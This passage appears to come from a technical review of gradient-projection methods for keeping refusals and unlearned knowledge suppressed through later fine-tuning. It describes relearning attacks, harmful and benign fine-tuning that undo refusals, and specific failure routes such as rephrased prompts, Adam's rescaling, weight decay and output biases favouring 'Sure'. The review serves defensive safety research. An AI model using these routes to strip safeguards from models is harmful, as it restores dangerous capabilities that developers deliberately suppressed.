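| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Harmful examples caused nearly all the damage to safety on the sentiment task, while benign data alone caused most of it on maths. Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety under benign data to catastrophic forgetting, and argue that harmful examples also conflict directly with what the model learned before. A-GEM worked well against the forgetting but much less well against the conflict.

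The proportion of harmful data can also matter. Another method in the study uses no stored refusals and instead keeps the model's internal signals on the new data close to their original values. Its harmful score on maths rose from 2.7 with 10 per cent harmful data to 55.6 with 20 per cent. DER's score was only 4.8 with 30 per cent.

A-GEM is a much looser constraint than GPM. Like GEM, it intervenes only when the new gradient g has a negative dot product with the old task's gradient, here s, the average over the stored safety examples. It then replaces g with

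g − (g·s / s·s) s.

A-GEM removes one direction from the gradient, and only when the batch as a whole conflicts with the stored examples. Suppose the benign examples in a batch contribute +0.3 to the dot product and the harmful ones −0.2. The total is positive, so A-GEM leaves the update unchanged, including the harmful part. GPM multiplies the whole gradient by a fixed matrix, which is equivalent to projecting each example's contribution separately. It therefore blocks the protected part of a harmful example's contribution however much benign data is in the batch. Because of this difference, the A-GEM figures don't show how well GPM would do, though they are good evidence that conflict is harder to handle than forgetting.

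The distinction between benign and mixed data is not always clear. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) weakened models' refusals of harmful requests using only harmless questions and answers. They reworded the questions so that the models at first tended to refuse them.

### What continual-learning benchmarks test

Standard continual-learning benchmarks come closest to benign fine-tuning. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs for classification. One gives each task its own classes, for example the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. The other keeps the same classes but transforms the images, for example by scrambling their pixels. Most benchmarks use separate classes, according to *Realistic Continual Learning Approach using Pre-trained Models* (2024).

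Neither design changes an image's label between tasks. Direct relearning makes the equivalent change by pairing a prompt that used to lead to a refusal with an answer. Most benchmarks also leave out a milder change, in which a later task brings new examples of an old class. *Continual Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2023) notes that it is unclear how current methods behave in that case.

A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method would resist direct relearning. The score may not even hold when the same data is arranged differently. Korte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. Cutting that path into shorter tasks changed which parts of it the network retained, even with the same total amount of training, and so did reversing the order of the tasks.

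### Identical and similar prompts

*TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical example of direct conflict between tasks. The old task pairs each input x with a label y, and the new task pairs −x with the same y. Since x and −x lie on the same line, the two tasks' inputs span the same subspace. Every gradient for the new task therefore lies inside the protected subspace, and projection reduces it to zero. The weights never change, although reversing their sign would solve the new task.

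Fine-tuning on a protected forbidden prompt has the same structure, so exact projection blocks it completely at any learning rate and for any number of steps.

Lin and colleagues see this rigidity as a defect. Their method keeps the old weights but lets each new task learn to rescale the part of them that lies in a related old task's subspace. In their example, multiplying that part by −1 would solve the new task. If the old task were refusing a harmful request, the same rescaling could restore the harmful answer, so changes that improve projection methods for continual learning may make them worse at keeping a behaviour suppressed.

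For a prompt that only resembles the protected one, exact projection merely slows learning, as the two-weight example showed. To see by how much, let the protected input (1, 0) in that layer be a forbidden prompt whose output should stay at 0. Someone fine-tunes the layer on a rephrased version, (0.9, 0.436), with a target of 1. The rephrased input has length 1. Of its squared length, 0.81 lies along the protected direction and 0.19 outside it. With learning rate η, each ordinary step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η, and each projected step multiplies it by 1 − 0.19η. At η = 0.1 these factors are 0.9 and 0.981, so the number of steps needed to cut the error to 1 per cent is

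ln 0.01 / ln 0.9 ≈ 44 without projection, and ln 0.01 / ln 0.981 ≈ 240 with it.

The same calculation for other inputs of length 1 shows how quickly the protection weakens as they move away from the protected one:

| Cosine with the protected input | Unprotected share of squared length | Steps to cut the error to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Never |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | About 2,300 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 240 |
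| 0.8 | 0.36 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 44 |

Delaying the behaviour's return from 44 steps to 240 is a small obstacle to a determined fine-tuner, who could cancel the delay in this example by raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.53. The delay may be enough when an ordinary user's data happens to contain a few similar prompts, because training might end before the behaviour returns. But the slowdown is the same whatever answer is being taught, so it would equally affect someone teaching the model a harmless answer to a similarly worded question.

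Projected training on the rephrased prompt ends near the weights (0, 2.29). The output for the original forbidden prompt is still exactly 0, but the output for a third phrasing, (0.95, 0.312), which never appeared in the training data, has risen to about 0.72. A developer who tested only the protected prompt would conclude that the suppression was intact.

Learning by this route also changes the output for the unrelated input (0, 1) by 2.29, compared with 0.44 after ordinary training, because all of the learning has to use the one free direction. A real layer has thousands of directions, so the change to any one unrelated input would probably be smaller. Adding the rephrased prompt to the protected set would close the route, but in a layer with two weights it would also leave no free direction for learning anything else.

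### When the weights still contain the knowledge

The calculation above assumes that fine-tuning has to teach the network the forbidden answer from scratch. If unlearning only suppressed the answer, a much smaller change may restore it, and that change might be in a part of the network that the projector does not cover.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which suppress the display of knowledge without removing it. In a simplified case, a forbidden question sends two signals of size 1 to a layer. One carries the stored answer with a weight of 1, and the other suppresses it with a weight of −1, so the output is 0. Suppose the suppressing signal also occurs alone in some harmless text, where the output should be 0 but is −1. Ordinary training on that text raises the suppressing weight to 0. The output for the forbidden question is then 1, although the training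 data never mentioned the subject. If the model had never learned the answer, both weights could be 0 from the start, and the same training would change nothing.

Exact projection would prevent this. Protecting the forbidden input (1, 1) restricts the weights to moving along (−1, 1), so training on the harmless text takes them from (1, −1) to (0, 0) and the forbidden output stays at 0. But if an earlier layer is unprotected, training there might weaken the suppressing signal from 1 to 0.9. A tenth of the stored answer would then reach the output, even if the protected weights stayed at (1, −1).

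*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that models with identical outputs can differ greatly in how fast they learn. The output for a forbidden input is w × u, where u is an internal signal produced by the input and w is the weight that carries it to the output. Setting w to 0 makes the output 0 whatever u is. One training step towards a target of 1 then raises the output by ηu², where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the gain is 0.1 if the signal is at full strength (u = 1), but only 0.001 if unlearning has also reduced the signal to 0.1.

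Testing the model's answers cannot detect this difference. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut the accuracy of Yi-6B, a language model, on the forgotten material from 78.9 per cent to zero. Jailbreak prompts and several other attempts to recover the knowledge without retraining failed, but a relearning attack brought accuracy back to 78.2 per cent.

Benign training can also bring back forgotten material by repairing damage that unlearning caused to related knowledge. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) traces this process in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. These store a row of numbers for each person, place or thing, and for each relation, such as "born in". They use the rows for a relation and the two things it connects to score how likely that fact is. Unlearning a fact shifts the rows for those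 two things, which also lowers the scores of true facts about them. Ordinary training on true facts moves the rows back and so restores the forgotten fact.

Even a model that had never seen the forgotten facts would recover some of them, because facts in a graph help predict one another. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave such a model the same further training as a comparison, and counted only the recovery beyond what it showed. In one test, a model treated with GraphDPO, a recent unlearning method, at first ranked the forgotten facts nearly as low as the comparison model did. Further training then restored about as much as GraphDPO had removed, even after subtracting the comparison model's recovery. A projector that protected the suppression of these facts would block some of this recovery, but it might also leave the damage to true facts about the same people and places unrepaired.

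Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that training the language model zephyr-7b-beta on school maths or news classification undid its unlearning of hazardous biology (*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The unlearning method RMU initially suppressed more of the knowledge than NPO, but its effect wore off faster.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the maths data as unrelated to the hazardous material because the weight changes from training on each have a cosine similarity near zero. This is weak evidence against interference. Two random directions among 7 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so almost any two tasks look perpendicular when you compare their total weight changes. Exact projection is far more specific, since it requires the update in each layer to have no component along any forbidden input.

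Results on unrelated data are mixed, as in the studies described earlier. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of samples related to the forget set fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. In *BLUR* (2025), all the benign data sets undid the unlearning to some extent, and those that overlapped more with the forget set undid more of it. Overlap raises the risk, but a developer cannot assume that training on an unrelated subject will leave the suppression intact.

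### Facts the model never learned

Direct relearning can also teach a model things it never knew. Li, Wang and colleagues examined this before designing their own defence, gradient sealing. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-weight model, on TOFU's questions about 180 of its 200 invented authors. They then gave 80 facts about the other 20 authors to a defender and 160 different facts to an attacker. The model had never trained on any of these facts, so the experiment tests the learning of new knowledge rather than the restoration of hidden knowledge.

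The defender applied standard unlearning methods to the 80 facts to guard against later training. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on the other 160 for 100 steps. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the result with extraction strength, which is the share of an answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake when given the preceding text. If a model gets the last three tokens of a ten-token answer right and the one before them wrong, the score is 0.3.

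Average extraction strength on the attacker's facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU. The RMU score started much lower but rose slightly more, so a low score before the attack did not mean the model would learn less.

Next they looked for where in the network this learning happens. They took a copy of the model from before any unlearning, trained it for ten steps on the defender's facts, and recorded how much the activity of each channel (one unit in a feed-forward layer) changed. They then trained a fresh copy on the attacker's facts. The channels that changed most in the first run also tended to change most in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.617, where 1 would mean the same order. The defender could therefore predict fairly well, without seeing the attacker's data, which channels the attack would use.

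When Li, Wang and colleagues stopped all updates to the 10 per cent of channels in each layer that they predicted would matter most, the gain in extraction strength fell by only 24.35 per cent. Blocking the same number of random channels reduced the gain less, which is evidence that the chosen channels contribute to the learning. But with the chosen channels blocked, about three-quarters of the gain remained, so the model could learn most of the material through the rest of the network.

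Li, Wang and colleagues made the test demanding by keeping the overall size of each update the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, so the weights outside the blocked channels moved further than they otherwise would have. The attention layers, which carry information between tokens, also stayed fully trainable. Gradient projection instead restricts every layer it covers, but only along the protected directions. Its effect here would depend on how far the attacker's questions overlapped with the defender's at each layer, which the channel experiment did not measure. The figure of 24.35 per cent comes from a single run on a small model and applies only to new learning. Restoring hidden knowledge probably takes fewer changes than learning new facts, so blocking the same share of channels might do even less to prevent it.

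## Estimation and optimiser errors that let forgetting through

Gradient projection keeps old outputs fixed only if the protected subspace is complete and every update is orthogonal to it. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, and methods that are nearly equivalent in theory can perform very differently.

Saha and colleagues introduced GPM in 2021 and compared it with OGD and OWM on permuted MNIST, a sequence of ten tasks. Each task uses the same images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order, and one small network with a single output layer must classify them all. The paper also used split CIFAR-100, in which a network learns 100 classes of small colour photographs in ten groups of ten. Each group has its own output layer, and the network is given each test image's group.

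They measured forgetting by backward transfer (BWT), the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the network has learned later ones. If R<sub>j,i</sub> is the accuracy on task i after training on task j, then for T tasks

BWT = Σ<sub>i&lt;T</sub> (R<sub>T,i</sub> − R<sub>i,i</sub>) / (T − 1).

A BWT of −0.14 means that accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 14 percentage points on average.

| Method | Permuted MNIST accuracy (%) | BWT | Split CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | BWT |
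|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 82.56 | −0.14 | Not tested | |
| OWM | 90.71 | −0.01 | 50.94 | −0.30 |
| A-GEM | 83.56 | −0.14 | 63.98 | −0.15 |
| EWC | 89.97 | −0.04 | 68.80 | −0.02 |
| GPM | 93.91 | −0.03 | 72.48 | 0.00 |
| All tasks trained together | 96.70 | | 79.58 | |

OWM forgot the least on the digits and the most on the photographs. Saha and colleagues concluded that it scales poorly to convolutional networks, which apply the same small table of weights to every patch of an image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, blame how OWM updates its projector. The constant α makes each update slightly inexact, and the errors accumulate. Wang, Li and colleagues also found it hard to choose a good α for every layer. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports a problem in OWM's mathematical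 derivation and a correction that raised accuracy significantly.

However, when Wang and colleagues ran OWM on split CIFAR-100 with a different convolutional network, ResNet-18, it reached 68.89 per cent accuracy and lost only 1.88 points on earlier tasks. The collapse in the GPM comparison may therefore be due as much to the network and settings as to the method. A developer who wants to protect a suppression would need to test the projector on their own model rather than rely on a good result from another network.

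### Too few examples

A projector can protect only the directions that appear in its examples, and n inputs span at most n directions. For split CIFAR-100, Saha and colleagues sampled 125 of the 4,750 training images in each task. In the last layer shared by all tasks, which had 2,048 inputs, GPM added between 93 and 113 directions per task. That is close enough to the limit of 125 that a larger sample would probably have revealed more. The missing directions did little harm here, since the network forgot almost nothing under GPM.

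Convolutional layers need fewer images because each image supplies many patches. Language models have a similar advantage because every token in a prompt supplies one input to each layer. But a thousand tokens from similar prompts may cover few of the directions that a differently worded prompt would use.

OWM can also leave input directions unprotected because it uses batch means. If a batch contains (1, 1) and (1, −1), the mean is (1, 0), and the update does not protect (0, 1). A later weight change of (0, 1) would raise the output for one input by 1 and lower it for the other by 1. Other batches with different means may provide some of the missing protection.

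To reduce the memory that OGD-style projection needs, *FOGO* (2026) compresses gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix of 1s and −1s, then looks for representative directions among the shorter vectors. The compression preserves distances between gradients only approximately, and halving the error takes about four times as many numbers per gradient.

In an image benchmark, the test images come from the same source as the sampled ones, so few of them lie far outside the protected subspace. Forbidden requests are less predictable, and if a developer samples only plain English questions, fine-tuning may weaken the refusal of the same requests when they are written in another language or placed inside code.

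### The energy threshold

Even with plenty of examples, GPM leaves the weakest directions unprotected. Saha and colleagues measured the effect by multiplying an old input by the total change in a layer's weights since the network learned that input's task. They call the result the interference activation, and it is zero if protection is perfect. On split CIFAR-100, its values spread widely around zero at low thresholds. As the threshold rose, the values moved closer to zero, forgetting fell and average accuracy improved. In the main experiment, they started the threshold at 0.97 and raised it by 0.003 with each task, reaching 0.997 by the tenth.

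Wang and colleagues report figures for a similar setting in their method, Adam-NSCL. The method leaves a direction free if its energy is less than *a* times the smallest energy in that layer, so raising *a* loosens the protection. They tested it on split CIFAR-100 and on 25 tasks made from TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs. BWT is in percentage points here.

| a | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | BWT | TinyImageNet accuracy (%) | BWT |
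|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.77 | −1.60 | 58.28 | −6.05 |
| 20 | 74.64 | −1.96 | 59.10 | −7.19 |
| 30 | 74.80 | −2.54 | 58.53 | −8.96 |
| 40 | 74.94 | −2.86 | 58.22 | −10.14 |
| 50 | 75.03 | −2.98 | 57.14 | −11.57 |

At a = 10 on CIFAR-100, the free directions held no more than 1.3 per cent of the energy in any of the four layers that Wang and colleagues plotted, yet the network forgot a little. Loosening the protection to a = 50 nearly doubled the forgetting but raised average accuracy, because the network learned each new task better. Tuning this setting for average accuracy, as is normal in continual learning, would therefore give weaker protection than is needed to keep a behaviour suppressed.

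The earlier calculation of how fast a layer learns a forbidden answer shows that the threshold makes projection delay this learning rather than block it completely. If 1 per cent of a protected prompt's energy lies outside the protected subspace, each projected step at a learning rate of 0.1 removes 0.1 per cent of the remaining error, and the layer comes within 1 per cent of the forbidden answer after about 4,600 steps. If 5 per cent lies outside, this takes about 920 steps.

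The delay could be much shorter for an unusual prompt, because the threshold applies to the examples as a group. Suppose a developer collects 100 forbidden inputs of length 1, of which 99 lie along one direction and the last is at right angles to it. The first direction holds 99 per cent of the energy, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps it and discards the other, which leaves the last input unprotected even though it was in the sample.

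### Biases, normalisation and output layers

Many layers add a bias, a trainable number that does not depend on the input, so that the output is Wx + b. Any change in b moves the output for every input by the same amount, and projecting the updates to W can't prevent it. One remedy is to treat b as an extra weight whose input is always 1. The protected input (1, 0) then becomes (1, 0, 1) and a new input (0, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1). The original inputs were at right angles, but the extended ones overlap, so the projector now removes the part of the new update that lies along the protected input.

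Normalisation layers have the same problem. They rescale signals and then multiply each one by a trainable gain, so changing a gain alters what every later layer receives. Saha and colleagues avoided both problems by using no biases and training the normalisation layers only on the first task. Wang and colleagues kept training their normalisation layers on later tasks, restrained only by an EWC penalty.

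Output layers also make image benchmarks easier than language modelling. On split CIFAR-100, GPM leaves the new task's output layer unconstrained, which is safe because old tasks never use it. A language model uses one output layer for all tasks. Saha and colleagues tested a setting closer to this by training a network on the ten digits one at a time and having it choose among all the digits learned so far. GPM's accuracy was 70.67 per cent and its BWT was −0.26, far worse than in their main experiments. A method that replayed generated examples reached 81.80 per cent with a BWT of −0.15. They concluded that this setting inevitably requires some replay of old data.

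A change unrelated to harmful content could be enough to undo a refusal. Suppose a model's output layer has a bias for each token, and for a forbidden prompt "Sorry" scores 5 as the first word and "Sure" scores 3. Fine-tuning on harmless answers that all begin with "Sure" might raise that token's bias by more than 2. The model would then start its reply to the forbidden prompt with "Sure", even if a projector had kept Wx unchanged. Freezing biases and gains, as LoRA normally does, prevents this and sacrifices little, because they are a tiny share of a model's weights.

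### Projection by layer or across the whole network

Methods like A-GEM, which remove a single conflicting direction from the gradient, can check for conflict across the whole network or in separate parts of it. If the new gradient's dot product with the old task's gradient is −2 in one layer and +3 in another, the total is +1, so a whole-network check finds no conflict and leaves the harmful change in the layer with the negative product uncorrected.

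*AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) makes this argument for projecting layer by layer. AEGIS protects a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, while the model learns to control a robot arm. Before the new training, it records the mean and variance of the signals in each of the model's 26 transformer layers (blocks that each contain several weight matrices). During training, it computes the gradient that would bring those statistics back to their old values. In each layer where the robot task's gradient conflicts with this restoring gradient, AEGIS removes the conflicting component.

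Singh also argues against projecting each weight matrix separately, saying it would disrupt the coordination between attention heads within a layer. The main results do not directly compare the three options. The objection is also weaker against GPM, which directly protects each matrix's output for the old inputs. If all those outputs stay fixed, the heads remain coordinated for the old inputs.

The AEGIS results suggest that a small component of the gradient can do a lot of damage. About half the layers conflicted with the restoring gradient at any given step, but AEGIS removed only 0.62 per cent of the gradient's energy on average. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's loss on held-out image questions rose from about 0.39 to 0.78 over 1,500 steps. With AEGIS it did not rise, and the model learned the robot data about as fast. Singh attributes this to the small component pointing the same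 way step after step, so that its effects add up. However, the 0.62 per cent comes from the AEGIS run, and the conflict may have been larger in ordinary fine-tuning as the model drifted.

If suppressions behave similarly, a projector that removed 99 per cent of the harmful movement could still fail over a long fine-tuning run. The remaining 1 per cent would matter little if its direction varied randomly from step to step, but training on forbidden answers would keep pushing the model in the same direction, so the small movements would add up.

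### How Adam undoes a projection

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent, in which the weights move exactly along the projected gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with consistently small gradients still change by a useful amount. Because each weight has its own divisor, the division can change the direction of the update.

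Suppose the protected input is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so a plain gradient step doesn't change the protected output. If Adam divides the gradient's entries by 2 and 1, the result is (0.5, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is −0.5. Each step then raises the protected output by half the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand such steps would raise it by 0.5. In a layer this small, the divisors could be this unequal if Adam's averages included gradients from before projection began. In a layer with many free directions, the divisors would usually differ even without those earlier gradients.

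*Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a running average of projected gradients stays out of the protected subspace as long as the projector does not change. But the optimiser's division step leaves part of the update in that subspace, so the paper does not claim exact preservation for its own projection method.

*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) notes that the papers on OWM, OGD and GPM used plain gradient descent and reported no results with Adam. In its experiment with a network learning three games in sequence, catastrophic forgetting returned when Adam used GPM's projected gradients.

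AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, write the update as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm,

where m is the running average of projected gradients and λ sets the strength of the decay. The projector acts on m but not on the decay, so the layer's output for a protected input shrinks along with the weights. With η = 0.00005 and λ = 0.1, it shrinks by about 5 per cent in 10,000 steps.

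A uniform 5 per cent shrinkage in one layer would not change which of two answers scored higher. The risk is greater if developers taught the model to refuse with a LoRA adapter and someone continues to train that adapter. Weight decay then pulls the adapter's update, BA, towards zero, which moves the weights back towards those of the original model, which did not refuse. B and A would each shrink by 5 per cent, so BA would shrink by almost 10 per cent over the same 10,000 steps.

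### Projecting the final update

Wang and colleagues had already solved this problem in 2021 with Adam-NSCL, which gives Adam the full gradient and projects the resulting step before applying it to the weights. In the example above, projecting (0.5, −1) removes its component along (1, 1) and leaves (0.75, −0.75), which does not affect the protected output. Adam-NSCL reached 73.77 per cent on split CIFAR-100, compared with 68.89 for OWM on the same network. The forgetting in the earlier table therefore came from other sources, such as the approximate null space and the normalisation layers.

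Projecting after Adam's rescaling may produce a step that no longer lowers the new task's loss. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) and Adam rescales it to (1, 2). Removing the component along (1, 1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), and a descent step based on that vector would raise the new task's loss. Wang and colleagues prove only that the projected step never points against Adam's own step, but in their experiments the loss on new tasks fell.

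In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order matters in a language model. Their method, Subspace Tuning, needs no old data. It applies SVD to each weight matrix and protects the input and output directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. They protected 99 per cent of the directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it for 60 Adam steps on eight easy completions, such as the capital of France. Every version learned these almost perfectly. The table shows where each version's weights moved and how much its loss on four unrelated sentences rose from about 2.8.

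| What the projector acts on | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and the final update | 0% | 3.28 |
| The final update only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting the gradient before Adam prevented most of the damage, even though most of the weight change was still in protected directions. Projecting both the gradient and the final update eliminated the change in those directions but did more harm. Chavan and colleagues attribute this to step size. A projected gradient is small, which makes Adam's divisors small and the steps along the free directions too large. The share of movement in protected directions is therefore an incomplete measure of safety, since large movements in the free directions can also damage behaviour that the projector covers only approximately.

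Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on four subjects produced the same pattern. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 37.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. It fell to 54.9 with Sculpting, which projects the gradient before AdamW, and to 79.6 with Subspace Tuning. Sculpting also removes fewer components from each update, so the order of operations explains only part of the gap between the two methods.

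Chavan and colleagues did not test refusals or unlearned knowledge. Subspace Tuning chooses its directions from the weights alone, and if suppression changed a model only slightly, that change might lie largely in the directions the method leaves free. The finding about Adam applies more directly to suppressed behaviours because it concerns how the update is calculated. If a developer applied GPM's formula and then ran AdamW, the projector would appear to work, but training would still change the weights along forbidden inputs. Projecting the complete weight change, including decay, removes this error with any optimiser.

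### Natural gradients and selective projection

Projecting last does not prevent forgetting if the stored directions are wrong. Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025), in *ONG*, combined OGD with the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F. This matrix measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. ONG projects after this multiplication, so no later rescaling alters the projected update. Yet on 15 permuted MNIST tasks it forgot 58.7 points on average, compared with 4.2 for OGD, and its final accuracy was 32.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 for OGD. It reached 96 per cent accuracy on the last task, but its accuracy on the first had fallen to 5 per cent.

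Yadav and colleagues conclude that naively combining the two ideas can cause problems. A likely reason is that ONG also multiplies the stored gradients by the inverse of F. If an old output has the gradient (1, 1) and the inverse of F is diag(0.5, 1), ONG stores (0.5, 1). The projector allows an update of (1, −0.5) because it is at right angles to the stored vector, but its dot product with the true gradient is 0.5, so the old output changes. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) instead builds the constraint from the Fisher matrices of both the old and new tasks, and also uses Fisher information to limit the size of each step. An update can satisfy the projector's constraint and still change the outputs a suppression forbids, so it is worth checking those outputs directly after training.

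Selective projection saves computation by projecting only some updates. Singh and colleagues compare each new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and take the highest cosine similarity. Their method applies the gradient unchanged if the similarity is high, discards it if the similarity is low, and projects it otherwise. This cut memory use by 90 per cent, but final accuracies on three permuted MNIST tasks were 76.0, 79.3 and 82.8 per cent, close to those of training with no protection (75.7, 81.7 and 83.5). Full OGD did little better in this test, at 79.3, 79.8 and 81.3 per cent.

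Singh and colleagues argue that sampling makes the method cautious, because checking fewer stored gradients can only lower the highest similarity and so lead to fewer unchanged updates. But a new gradient can be very similar to one stored gradient and still conflict with another. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the new gradient is (1, 0). It matches the first, so the method applies it in full, although its cosine with the second is −0.6 and the step worsens performance on the second gradient's task. If the first gradient came from an ordinary skill and the second from a refusal, an update that improved the skill could be applied without projection and weaken the refusal.

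## How protected directions use up the room for learning

A layer with d inputs has only d perpendicular directions, so if a projector protects k of them, d − k remain free. GPM adds protected directions after each task and never removes any, so k can only grow. When k reaches d, the projector turns every update into zero and the layer can learn nothing more.

The number of free directions also limits how much a layer can learn before that point. With d − k free directions, a linear layer can set its output independently for at most d − k new inputs.

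### How quickly the space fills

Saha and colleagues trained a network with GPM on five dissimilar image collections in turn: everyday photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers, letters in different typefaces, and clothing. By the end, GPM had constrained 78 per cent of the gradient space. They warn that dissimilar tasks fill GPM's memory faster, and that the network can't learn anything new once that memory is full. The size of the network therefore limits how many such tasks it can learn.

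The accuracy scores did not reflect this shortage. The network averaged 91.22 per cent on the five tasks, almost matching the 91.54 per cent of a network trained on all of them together, and BWT was only −0.01. These scores cover tasks the network has already learned, so they can stay high until very little room is left for the next task.

Similar tasks use less space because GPM adds only directions that its memory does not already cover. With the same type of network, 20 tasks from one photograph collection, miniImageNet, filled 76 per cent of the memory, or about 4 per cent per task, compared with 16 per cent for the dissimilar collections. The ten CIFAR-100 tasks filled about 55 per cent of the memory in a different network.

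A higher energy threshold also fills the space faster. For the permuted digits, Saha and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99 in every layer except the first, which held 87 per cent of the network's weights. They used 0.95 there to make new tasks easier to learn. A developer trying to keep a behaviour suppressed would want a high threshold in every layer, which would leave less room for new learning.

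Protected directions can hurt learning well before they fill the space. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* describes a network that learned six Atari games in sequence. The network scored far lower on the fifth game with GPM than with a method that allowed some movement in protected directions, which the paper attributes to GPM's strict constraints.

### Why counting directions understates the cost

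The number of free directions matters less than how much of a useful input's energy lies in them. For a new input x, this free share is

f = ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖² = 1 − ‖Mᵀx‖² / ‖x‖²,

where P is the projector and the columns of M are the protected directions. At a small learning rate, the layer needs about 1/f times as many steps to learn from x. The weights must also move 1/√f times as far to produce the same change in output. If f is 0.01, learning takes 100 times as many steps and the weights move ten times as far, which could disturb other behaviour that the projector does not cover.

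If inputs were spread evenly over all directions, f would average (d − k)/d, and counting directions would be enough. Real inputs are much more concentrated. In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) examined one layer of IBM's language model Granite 8B. On data from a task the model had already learned, the layer's inputs had components of 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8 along the three directions to which it responded most strongly. Energy is the square of the component, so the first direction carried about nine times as much energy as the second and 950 times as much as the third. If harmless and forbidden prompts share a direction like the first, protecting it would block most of what the layer could learn from harmless text.

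The following calculation is illustrative, with invented proportions. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs, and suppose that 100 directions carry features common to all text, such as grammar and the form of a question. A typical harmless input has 60 per cent of its energy in those directions and the other 40 per cent spread evenly over the remaining 3,996. Prompts from each forbidden domain, such as nerve agents or malware, occupy the 100 common directions and 300 of their own. After m domains the projector protects 100 + 300m directions, and the free share of a harmless input's energy is

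f = 0.4 × (3,996 − 300m) / 3,996.

| Forbidden domains | Protected directions | Free directions | Free share of a harmless input's energy | Training steps needed, relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 400 | 90% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 61% | 25% | 4 |
| 10 | 3,100 | 24% | 10% | 10 |
| 13 | 4,000 | 2% | 1% | 104 |

The first domain uses less than 10 per cent of the directions but blocks 63 per cent of the energy, because it includes the common ones. Later domains add fewer steps at first, but the number of steps rises steeply as the space runs out, and a fourteenth domain would not fit. Subjects also differ from the average. Ordinary biology lessons probably share more directions with forbidden biology than cookery does, so the projector would slow learning in biology more.

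A developer could estimate before training how much the protected directions would limit learning. To find which old tasks resemble a new one, Lin and colleagues take one batch of new data, compute the gradient in each layer and project it onto each old task's subspace. If the projection is nearly as long as the gradient, the two tasks are closely related in that layer. Projecting the gradient onto the whole protected subspace would show how much of the first update a projector would remove.

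### Methods that reopen protected directions

Several methods recover room by allowing some movement inside the protected subspace. Scaled gradient projection (SGP) starts from the observation that GPM treats all its stored directions as equally important, even though old data uses some far more than others. SGP gives direction i an importance

λ<sub>i</sub> = (α + 1)σ<sub>i</sub> / (ασ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>max</sub>),

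where σ<sub>i</sub> is its singular value, σ<sub>max</sub> is the largest one and α is a setting. It then multiplies the gradient along that direction by 1 − λ<sub>i</sub>. In the earlier GPM example, the two stored directions had singular values of 10 and 3. With α = 10, their importances are 1 and 0.825, so SGP blocks the first completely but lets through 17.5 per cent of the movement along the second. As later tasks use the same directions, SGP adds to their importance up to a maximum of 1. Very large values of α turn it back into GPM.

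Trust-region gradient projection (TRGP) is the rescaling method of Lin and colleagues described earlier. The SGP paper compares both methods with GPM:

| Method | Split CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | BWT | miniImageNet accuracy (%) | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.48 | 0.00 | 60.41 | 0.00 |
| TRGP | 74.46 | −0.01 | 60.93 | 0.00 |
| SGP | 76.05 | −0.01 | 62.83 | −0.01 |
| All tasks trained together | 79.58 | | 69.46 | |

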